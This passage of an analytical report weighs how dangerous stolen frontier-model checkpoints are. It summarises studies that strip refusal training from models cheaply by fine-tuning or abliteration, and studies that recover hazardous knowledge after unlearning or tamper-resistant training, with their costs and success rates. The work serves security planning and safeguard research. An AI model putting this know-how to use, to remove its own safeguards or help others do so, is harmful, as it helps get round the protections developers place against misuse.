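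Longer pretraining may make a model more easily damaged by changes to its weights. In small models trained for a study of this effect, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer the pretraining had lasted. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so at some point the extra damage may outweigh the extra knowledge gained from longer pretraining.

This effect probably matters little for frontier models. Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The smaller model had been trained on over 2,000 tokens per parameter when the effect appeared. A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens has a ratio of only 20. If the effect depends on this ratio, which is an inference, a frontier checkpoint would be far below the level at which it appears.

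Learning-rate decay may also make a model harder to adapt. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without it. Without decay, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points below the best alternative after pretraining but 1.1 points above it after fine-tuning. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text. A real checkpoint from before the decay has been trained on less text than the final model, which could easily cancel a one-point advantage.

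Later in training, the choice of checkpoint can determine whether the next stage works. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model from checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through its fine-tuning data. The runs from the earliest and latest checkpoints eventually collapsed, so the middle one was the better starting point.

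These cases don't matter to a thief who only wants to run the model, and the final checkpoint is normally the most capable. A stronger reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint is that it may not have been trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Resuming the run

A full training state lets a thief carry on where the developer stopped, but the optimiser state saves less work than its size suggests. Adam's running averages depend mostly on recent steps. The average of squared gradients, v, mostly reflects the last 20 steps if β₂ is 0.95 and the last 1,000 if it is 0.999. The larger OLMo 3 model trained for about 579,000 steps. In a run of that length, a thief with only the weights could probably rebuild both averages in less than 0.2 per cent of the steps. Training might be unstable at first, and careful engineers would begin with a low learning rate. No study seems to have measured how much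 such a restart sets back training at frontier scale.

To continue the training run exactly, a thief also needs the developer's data in the original order. A thief without it can still train the checkpoint on other data, but will get a different model.

Computing power is the larger obstacle. Assume that the trillion-parameter model has read 16 of its 20 trillion tokens when somebody steals it, that one Nvidia H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, and that it rents for $2 an hour. The last 4 trillion tokens then take

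6 × 10¹² × 4 × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

or nearly 17 million chip-hours. That costs about $33 million and would keep a thousand chips busy for almost two years. (A model that uses only some of its weights for each token would need correspondingly less.)

Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens takes about 4,200 chip-hours and costs about $8,000. The weights and optimiser values would fill the memory of at least 175 such chips, so the thief also needs a cluster and people who can split a model across it. A criminal group might manage that, but only a state or a large company could realistically finish the pretraining.

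Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen weights, which a thief can use immediately, with stolen research ideas, whose value depends on the thief's own chips, data and engineers. An intermediate checkpoint falls between the two. The earlier the checkpoint, the more of these resources the thief has to supply, and a thief who can supply everything needed might do better to download a strong open-weight model and start from that.

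### What a series of checkpoints reveals

Checkpoints may also expose the developer's training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A competitor can apply a training method to every later model, so in some respects it is worth more than any single set of weights. In their example, someone who had obtained the technique of training on human preferences before it was published could have improved every model they trained afterwards, even though the technique alone would not have given them a model.

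One checkpoint shows the precision of the numbers and probably the architecture. A series should show more, but no study appears to have measured this, so what follows is inference. With Adam, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so a thief could roughly estimate the learning rate from the distance between neighbouring checkpoints and see when the developer began to lower it. Running the same tests on each checkpoint would show when particular abilities appeared. A jump in scores like OLMo 2's would show when mid-training started, and the subjects that improved would hint at the data. If the archive also holds abandoned runs, a competitor would learn which ideas not to try.

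A full training state would spare the thief some of this detective work, because the settings saved in it usually include the learning rate.

Checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage might even allow a thief to skip some training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the weights move in nearly a straight line during this stage. With copies θ₁ and θ₂ from steps t₁ and t₂, one could estimate the weights at a later step t as

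θ(t) ≈ θ₂ + (θ₂ − θ₁) × (t − t₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

The paper proposes extrapolation as a way to make training cheaper. It is unknown whether extrapolation would work on a frontier model or over long distances.

Even a complete series of checkpoints leaves out a lot, including the code that filtered the data, the graders used in reinforcement learning and the reasons for each decision. A competitor who mainly wants the method has easier ways to get it. An employee, for example, can explain in one conversation what a thief would have to work out from terabytes of numbers. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated both spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

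## What a model without refusal training adds to the harm

The helpful-only model, nearly the finished product without its refusals, is probably the copy that a developer would least like to lose.

But there is a simple argument that the missing refusals matter less than they seem to. Whoever steals the final weights can alter them, and one possible alteration is to remove the refusals. If that is cheap and does little damage, a thief with the final weights soon has something very like the helpful-only copy. The marginal hazard of a stolen checkpoint is the harm it makes possible beyond what the thief could do with models already available to them. For a thief who has the final weights,

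marginal hazard of the helpful-only copy = harm with the helpful-only copy − harm with the final weights after removing the refusals

The difference comes down to the cost of the removal, the delay, and any loss of quality.

The argument assumes that the thief has the final weights or could get them just as easily. A thief who can reach only the helpful-only copy gains a whole frontier model by taking it, even if someone else could have removed the refusal training from a different copy.

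### The price of removing refusals

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers train GPT-3.5 Turbo further without access to its weights. Training on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, made the model responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. Harmless training data also weakened the refusals, though less, so a thief who retrains a stolen model for an unrelated purpose may unintentionally remove some of them.

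Two other studies from the same month used weights that anyone could download. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model. The abstract reports that this cost less than $200 and that the model kept its general capabilities. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to the largest model in that family. A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and estimated that the computing needed had fallen from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024.

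Those models were small by current standards, so results on larger and newer ones matter more. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their refusal training. They measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests and, separately, how much it knew. The knowledge test used multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance rose steeply after removal but knowledge barely changed, so refusal training had hidden what the models knew without reducing it.

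OpenAI studied the same problem before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

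The published evidence closest to the frontier concerns Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions finished evaluating it in April 2026. They judged its dual-use capabilities (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Kimi K2.5*, an automatically drafted summary of the same work, gives the results of an attempt to remove the model's refusals. Both accounts are second-hand, so their exact figures should be treated with some caution.

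| Study | Model | What the removal took | Harmful requests refused afterwards | Ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | Under $200 and one chip | About 1% | Kept on two general benchmarks |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama 3, 1 to 405 billion parameters | 51 training examples | As few as 5%, from over 95% for most models | Knowledge unchanged; answers to harmless questions typically 10 to 30 points worse |
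| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Extra training with OpenAI's own tools | Close to 0% | Kept on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Kimi K2.5 | Under $500 and about ten hours | 5%, from 100% | Core capabilities kept |

The price has not risen much with model size. Even $500 is less than 0.001% of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4.

The same holds for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model. At the earlier estimate of about $8,000 per billion tokens, fine-tuning it on a thousand examples of a thousand tokens each would cost about $8. The thief would spend far more on skilled labour and chips. But holding the model's 2 TB of weights in memory takes at least 25 chips with 80 GB each, so anyone able to run the stolen model already has much of the equipment.

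Dombrowski and colleagues roughly estimate how dangerous a model is in practice by multiplying its compliance rate by its knowledge. The largest Llama 3 model answered about 85 per cent of the biology questions correctly. If it complied with 5 per cent of dangerous requests, it would score 0.04. If it complied with 95 per cent, the best rate that removing refusals achieved for any Llama model, it would score 0.81. A perfect helpful-only version would always comply and score 0.85. On this measure, a thief who had to remove refusals from the final weights would get 95 per cent of what the helpful-only copy offers. The measure is crude because it assumes that a model answers questions about weapons as well as harmless exam questions.

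In both families, the gap between models with and without refusals widened with model size, because larger models have more knowledge for refusals to withhold. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, answered only about 55 per cent of the biology questions correctly, so removing its refusals exposed less knowledge.

### How far the evidence reaches

Refusal rates are imprecise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to a fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. The difference between 1 and 5 per cent in the table may therefore mean nothing, but the fall from nearly always refusing to hardly ever refusing is much too large for such changes to explain.

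Any improvement in refusal training since 2023 has been uneven. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tried to remove refusal from five older open models and their newer counterparts. Depending on the pair and the method, the newer model kept between 26 percentage points less refusal and 37 points more than the older one. Each attempt had a small fixed budget, so a patient thief might remove more. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still describes safety training as shallow and cheap to reverse once someone has the weights.

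Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, describes removing refusals from frontier-scale models as uncertain and often damaging to performance in *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article in the West Point journal CTC Sentinel. But he adds that large open-weight systems have lost their refusals within days of release, and that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Nobody outside the company could tell him whether its successor, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, would resist removal.

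Hadley also writes that he knows of no developer of a major open-weight model that has published an attempt to strip the model's safeguards. He overlooks OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, but his complaint seems fair for most of the industry. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models in this way.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns closed models. Every model whose refusals outsiders removed in these studies had public weights, except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wallace and colleagues also trained OpenAI's closed model o4-mini not to refuse, but they had the developer's own access and tools. An archive at OpenAI or Anthropic holds models that outsiders have never been able to alter freely. A developer that works its values into many stages of training, as Anthropic does, may produce refusals that are harder to separate from the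 rest of the model. Some developers may also add safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. Relying on either without testing would be unwise, but treating $500 as the known price of removing a closed frontier model's refusals would also be wrong.

### A base model still has to become an assistant

A base model has no refusals to remove, but it is much harder to use than a helpful-only model. It only continues text, so even a practised user has to work to get each useful answer out of it.

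Like the product, the helpful-only model answers follow-up questions and, if the developer has trained it to, operates a browser or runs code. This helps with a long project, where most of the work is finding out what went wrong and trying again. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to approximate the most an attacker could get by tricking the real o3. A base model would have been a poor choice, because an attacker who tricks the product still gets a trained assistant.

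A model without refusal training is mostly just easier to use than the base model, which already has much of the knowledge. The larger OLMo 3 model reached most of its final score on a how-to test before instruction training, but the test described each task more fully than an unskilled user would.

A thief can use public training data to turn a base model into an assistant. The computing for the trillion-parameter model might cost a few thousand dollars, based on the earlier estimate for a billion tokens. The assistant would follow instructions but would probably lack much of the finished model's skill at long tasks.

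For a thief who wanted to use the model straight away, the helpful-only copy would be the most useful, followed closely by the final weights, with the base model much less useful than either. The base model's lack of refusals does little to narrow this gap, because refusals are the easiest thing for a thief to remove from the final model. The base model might be more useful than the final weights only if the final model's safeguards resisted removal.

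### What people have done with models that don't refuse

A model that complies with every request adds harm only to the extent that it helps people achieve more than they could with other resources, such as a search engine. Researchers call this added help uplift.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and its plans scored 25 per cent. Another group also had a version of the model without safeguards, and its plans scored 63 per cent. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for dangerous biological help but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3, a level of its safety policy that requires stronger filters on the product and better protection of the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released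 models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

The trial is good evidence that a model that doesn't refuse helps people write better plans, but much weaker evidence that it helps them build weapons. The groups were small, and the graders marked written plans that nobody had to carry out. A plan that looks complete to a grader can still fail at the first step that requires hands-on skill.

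Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. The models showed no benefit on the primary measure, which was the share of people who completed the core tasks. That share was 5.2 per cent in the group with models and 6.6 per cent in the other group.

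Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few finishers, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. Unlike the completion rates, the other results slightly favored the group with models, which did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A pooled analysis estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction and a substantial increase.

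The two trials are broadly consistent, since models seem to improve written work sooner than laboratory work. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found a similar split. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it beat the human expert baseline of only about 20 per cent. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

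According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of their internal biology tests and trailed it on the rest. They acknowledge that most of their tests used harmless stand-ins and that better tools or more training data might have drawn out more ability.

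All these results concern models from 2025. Models from 2026 were considerably stronger, and no laboratory trial of novices using them seems to have been published. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's overall assessment of its own model, and it cannot be compared directly with a controlled trial.

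Anthropic describes uplift for "well-resourced" groups. A group with money, laboratories and trained staff could also hire someone to remove the refusal training from the final weights, so it could get that uplift from either the final model or the helpful-only version. The helpful-only version matters more for novices, for whom the laboratory evidence of uplift is weakest.

In a pilot described in CTC Sentinel, counter-terrorism researchers at Hadley's organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests connected with terrorism. Two of the models were community versions with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Ordinary models were not reliably safe either. Presenting a request as research, without changing its technical content, raised compliance across the sample from 17 to 42 per cent. Fifteen of the 27 models gave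 at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the team could find with web searches.

The pilot allowed one request and one answer, with no retry after a refusal, so persistent users would probably get more help. It compared the models' answers with search results but did not test whether anyone could act on the answers. Even so, it suggests that part of what a helpful-only model offers is convenience, because a plotter can already get some of the same help from models that still have refusal training.

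In cybersecurity, missing refusals may add even less to the harm. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals gained nothing there. Every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless OpenAI supplied hints, mostly because of general errors such as giving up too early or mishandling tools. Young cites another study in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 per cent but improved the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Hackers need a model's skill more than its compliance, and models have become far more skilled since then, so the theft of any capable copy is now more dangerous, with or without refusals.

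### Who would still prefer the helpful-only copy

The people who removed refusals in these studies were machine learning specialists. A disgruntled employee or a lone criminal may be able to copy a file but not know how to retrain a very large model. Such a thief might be able to cause harm with a stolen model only if it were the helpful-only copy, which would not need retraining to remove refusals.

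A model without refusal training helps thieves who couldn't remove refusals themselves, but there are probably few of them. Somebody who steals a full-size frontier model has to spread it over dozens of chips and get an unfamiliar architecture to run, perhaps without the developer's software. That is likely to be at least as hard as removing refusals. Only one person has to remove them, because others can reuse the result. The add-on that strips refusals from a Llama 3 model takes up less than 100 megabytes, according to *Badllama 3*, and anyone with the same model can attach it. Once stolen weights start to circulate, a stripped version would presumably circulate with them, as already happens with open-weight models.

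The objection is stronger for compressed copies. At 4 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which a small group could rent. Compressed models can be hard to alter, however. Dombrowski and colleagues had to build a separate process to fine-tune a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter model, and could not apply their other removal method to it. A thief who stole a compressed helpful-only model left over from testing would avoid both problems, so this may be the refusal-free copy that most deserves attention.

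Speed is a less persuasive reason. A delay of ten hours, or even a few days, makes no practical difference to a biological project that takes months, and the developer cannot use the time to recall the weights. Such a delay could matter to an intruder who has only a weekend on someone else's machines, or to a hacker racing to exploit a flaw before it is fixed.

The loss of quality is harder to judge. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models lost less. Their other method left quality almost unchanged. OpenAI kept general ability with only mild adjustments to its training settings, but few thieves would have OpenAI's tools.

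Short tests may also miss damage that matters in long tasks. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a 20-step task, removing refusals lowers the success rate for each step from 95 to 94 per cent. A benchmark of single questions would hardly show the change, but the chance of completing the whole task would fall from 36 to 29 per cent, a loss of about a fifth. Nobody has published such a measurement for a frontier model with its refusals removed.

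Removing a model's refusals can also change its judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares how ordinary and stripped models from two families, Gemma and Qwen, placed bets. The stripped versions bet on a rise more often, by 12 percentage points in one family and 7 in the other, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own decisions. The Gemma model became less confident and the Qwen model more confident. Neither the ordinary nor the stripped models showed real skill at betting. A plotter who relied on a stripped model to find weaknesses in a plan might therefore get worse advice than the original would have given.

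But the developer's helpful-only copy may have similar faults, because it may also have gone through refusal training. Anthropic made its own by removing safeguards, and OpenAI made the refusal-free version of gpt-oss by further training a near-final checkpoint. The developer's version is probably still better than a thief's, because the developer has better tools and more data.

Whichever copy a thief takes, they escape the safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers, monitoring and the power to close accounts. This makes every theft worse, but it gives the thief no special reason to prefer the helpful-only version.

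If anything, safeguards outside the model strengthen the central argument. A developer that relies mainly on classifiers may leave the final model itself fairly willing to help, much as gpt-oss was with cybersecurity tasks. A thief would then have little refusal training to remove from the final weights, and would gain even less from also having the helpful-only copy.

For an archive, where a copy is kept probably matters more than whether it refuses. Take the earlier example of a main store with a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft and a neglected machine with a 10 per cent chance, and set the harm from stolen final weights at 100 units. With the main store alone, the expected harm is 1 unit a year. A duplicate of the final weights on the neglected machine raises it to 10.9. If the neglected machine instead holds a helpful-only copy that would do 5 per cent more harm, the expected harm is

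0.10 × 105 + 0.90 × 0.01 × 100 = 11.4

The extra copy accounts for 9.9 units of the increase, and its lack of refusals accounts for 0.5. If the likely thieves are unskilled, so that the helpful-only copy would do 50 per cent more harm, its lack of refusals adds 5 units, about half as much as the badly protected copy itself. A developer that locked away its helpful-only models but left duplicates of the final weights on ordinary machines would protect against only the smaller part of the risk.

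## Earlier checkpoints that undo stronger safeguards

A helpful-only copy adds little to the harm as long as a thief can easily remove the refusals from the final weights. Researchers are working on safeguards that would make the final model much harder to alter, mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can try to alter. If such a safeguard works, a checkpoint saved before the developer applied it becomes the easier target, and its marginal hazard grows with the strength of the safeguard. In the previous example, stolen final weights did 100 units of harm and the helpful-only copy 105. Suppose a strong safeguard limits the harm from the final weights to 30 units, while a checkpoint from just before the safeguard would still allow 95. The earlier checkpoint then has a marginal hazard of 65 units, compared with 5 for the helpful-only copy.

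Most tests of these safeguards use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons work. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and a high score doesn't mean a model could help anyone build a weapon.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can remove documents on a hazardous subject from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged every document containing at least two terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining set and 9 per cent of the set for the final training phase. The milder filter used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents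 to keep, and kept about half of those in the final phase.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the later safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

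O'Brien and colleagues point out that ten thousand steps is not a lot, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run many more. At the earlier estimate of $8,000 per billion tokens, training on 300 million tokens would cost only about $2,400, even for the trillion-parameter model. The team expects a thief's main difficulty to be finding good training text, since WMDP and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make. The experiment also used weak models, which the team trained only until the unfiltered one answered half of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

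Filtering a model's pretraining data doesn't stop it from using hazardous information in a prompt. Circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text, did block this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put hazardous information in the prompt. Developers apply circuit breaking after pretraining, so a thief with an earlier filtered checkpoint would not have to undo it.

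Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtering set larger models back further on the removed subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, also reports that filtering improves with scale, though it warns against making filtering the only safeguard. But the hypothetical model is 200 times the size of a 5-billion-parameter model.

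A filter that misses some hazardous text is a bigger worry. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, so the filter missed about half of the hazardous text. The resulting model did as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 per cent of its training.

Filtering the training data is the only safeguard discussed here that can also protect earlier checkpoints. If the filter works and the developer applies it from the first step, the intermediate checkpoints, the base model and any helpful-only version all lack the removed material, as the final model does. A thief who takes an older copy avoids the refusals but still has to teach the model the missing subject.

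The developer may still have the filtered knowledge in checkpoints from another run. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered sister model with the same architecture on the same number of tokens to measure what the filter had changed. They released it, which was reasonable for such a weak model. A frontier developer is unlikely to pay for two full-size runs, but it may have an unfiltered pilot model, or last year's product, trained before it adopted filtering. If the developer starts filtering halfway through a run, the checkpoints from the first half will have been trained on unfiltered data.

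The removed documents are also a hazard, because they are the training text that a thief with a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs. A developer that keeps these documents should protect them as carefully as an unfiltered checkpoint.

Several frontier developers have said they filter pretraining data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, as of August 2025 none had explained exactly what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell what knowledge a given frontier checkpoint lacks.

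### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to take knowledge out of a model that already has it. The developer usually does this after pretraining, so every earlier checkpoint still has the knowledge. One widely used method is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It trains the model to make this quantity small, averaged over many texts:

‖h(x) − cu‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is hazardous text, y is ordinary text, and h is the model's internal state at a chosen layer. The first term pushes h towards a fixed random direction u, with strength c, when the model processes hazardous text. The second term keeps h for ordinary text close to h₀, its value before unlearning, and α sets the weight of this term. A model can satisfy the formula by processing hazardous text badly while keeping the underlying knowledge.

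Knowledge removed by unlearning appears to be recoverable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which attackers could recover more than 88 per cent of the knowledge that leading methods had removed.

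Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on recent open models. Of the usable methods, RMU removed the most biology knowledge from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, lowering its WMDP biology score from 83.2 to 44.1 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with the life-science material removed, then raised the score to 78.3 per cent.

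Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model acquired the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones, and the removal was much harder to reverse. Partly randomising the old weights, instead of starting from scratch, also helped. By contrast, when they trained an existing model to imitate one that had never seen the hazardous material, a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. This suggests that a model's starting weights matter more than the outputs it learns to imitate. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps.

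A thief with an archived copy from before the unlearning can get around every version of the method. After ordinary unlearning, the thief hardly needs that copy, because the removed knowledge is so easy to restore from the final weights. Distillation makes the knowledge harder to restore, so the thief has much more reason to look for the copy. The developer then has to worry about both the original model and the unlearned model that served as the teacher, since a thief could restore the teacher's removed knowledge by ordinary fine-tuning.

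### Training that resists later fine-tuning

Another approach is to leave the knowledge in place and try to make the refusals permanent. In a method called TAR, for example, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working. Because this happens near the end of training, a checkpoint saved beforehand has all of the model's knowledge but lacks the resistance to fine-tuning attacks.

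*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, in nine ways. It searched through 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. It rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

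TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also greatly lowered the model's score on the general test. Even before any attack, the defended model scored about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

The team also ran its own tests of seven defences on three models. One, Booster, did well against a weak attack of 64 steps in which only 2 per cent of the data was harmful, cutting one model's post-attack harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR got the score below 0.82 on any model, even with carefully tuned settings. Such defences may protect a customer who fine-tunes a model on slightly contaminated data, but they do little against a determined thief.

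Developers should be wary of the figures in papers that propose these defences. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that such papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that a model that strongly resists fine-tuning can still fail against simpler attacks that involve no training, if the harmful knowledge remains in its weights.

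Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, with a few tests at 32 and 70 billion. A frontier developer may have a better method that it has not published. If so, its older checkpoints matter more, because copies saved before the training don't have the resistance. A thief can usually defeat the published methods without an older copy.

### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

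A developer can also try to collect the hazardous knowledge in one part of the model and then delete that part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some parameters for this at the start of pretraining. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the software switches those parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any parameter. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

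They tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using biology as the hazardous subject. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to raise the model's biology knowledge to its normal level. It took the same number after strict data filtering, but only 13 million after RMU. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent.

Roland and colleagues give each sensitive subject its own small module, so that one training run can provide several versions of a model. Switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. When half of the data was unlabelled, switching modules off worked better than filtering, and the model did only as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs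 related unlabelled text. However, their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens, and they did not test whether the separation survives instruction training or reinforcement learning.

Both methods require a developer to plan the removal before pretraining. Jin and colleagues' method works after pretraining, on mixture-of-experts models. These divide part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The team added 8 experts to the 256 in each layer, copying the ones the router chose more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then trained the model so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and ordinary text changed only the old ones. Finally, they removed the new experts and applied a small amount of RMU to clean up what remained.

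On the Qwen3.5 model, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent, with much of the loss in biology and health. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology score rose to only 42.8 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for RMU.

That figure overstates the method's protection against theft. The team fine-tuned the complete model and removed the new experts afterwards, so those experts absorbed much of the hazardous knowledge that came back. A thief with the final weights would have to fine-tune a model that already lacked those experts. When Jin and colleagues did this, the score rose to 63.0 per cent, reversing about 60 per cent of the drop caused by the removal. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, and a thief who trained the model on biology would presumably recover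 more.

An archived copy that still has the removable parameters defeats this safeguard. All three teams present such parameters at least partly as a way to separate dangerous abilities from general ones. The developer may have a good reason to keep a complete copy, because two of the teams want trusted users to have the complete version. Restoring the removed experts to the Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent.

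Anyone who already had the final weights would need only the removed experts, which make a small file. They are eight of 264 experts, or about 3 per cent. If the trillion-parameter model consisted mostly of experts, the removed ones would take up about 60 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit office connection could send in eight minutes.

| Safeguard | When the developer applies it | What an earlier checkpoint of the run contains | How durable it proved | Does an archived copy defeat it? |
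|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before the first training step | The same gap as the final model | Held against about 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning in 6.9-billion-parameter models | Not a copy from the same run, but an unfiltered sister model would |
| Unlearning | After pretraining | All the knowledge | Harmless fine-tuning reversed most of it; distillation did better in small models | Yes |
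| Tamper-resistant training | During safety training | All the knowledge and no resistance | No tested defence withstood full-strength attacks and kept the model useful | Yes, though a thief can usually do without it |
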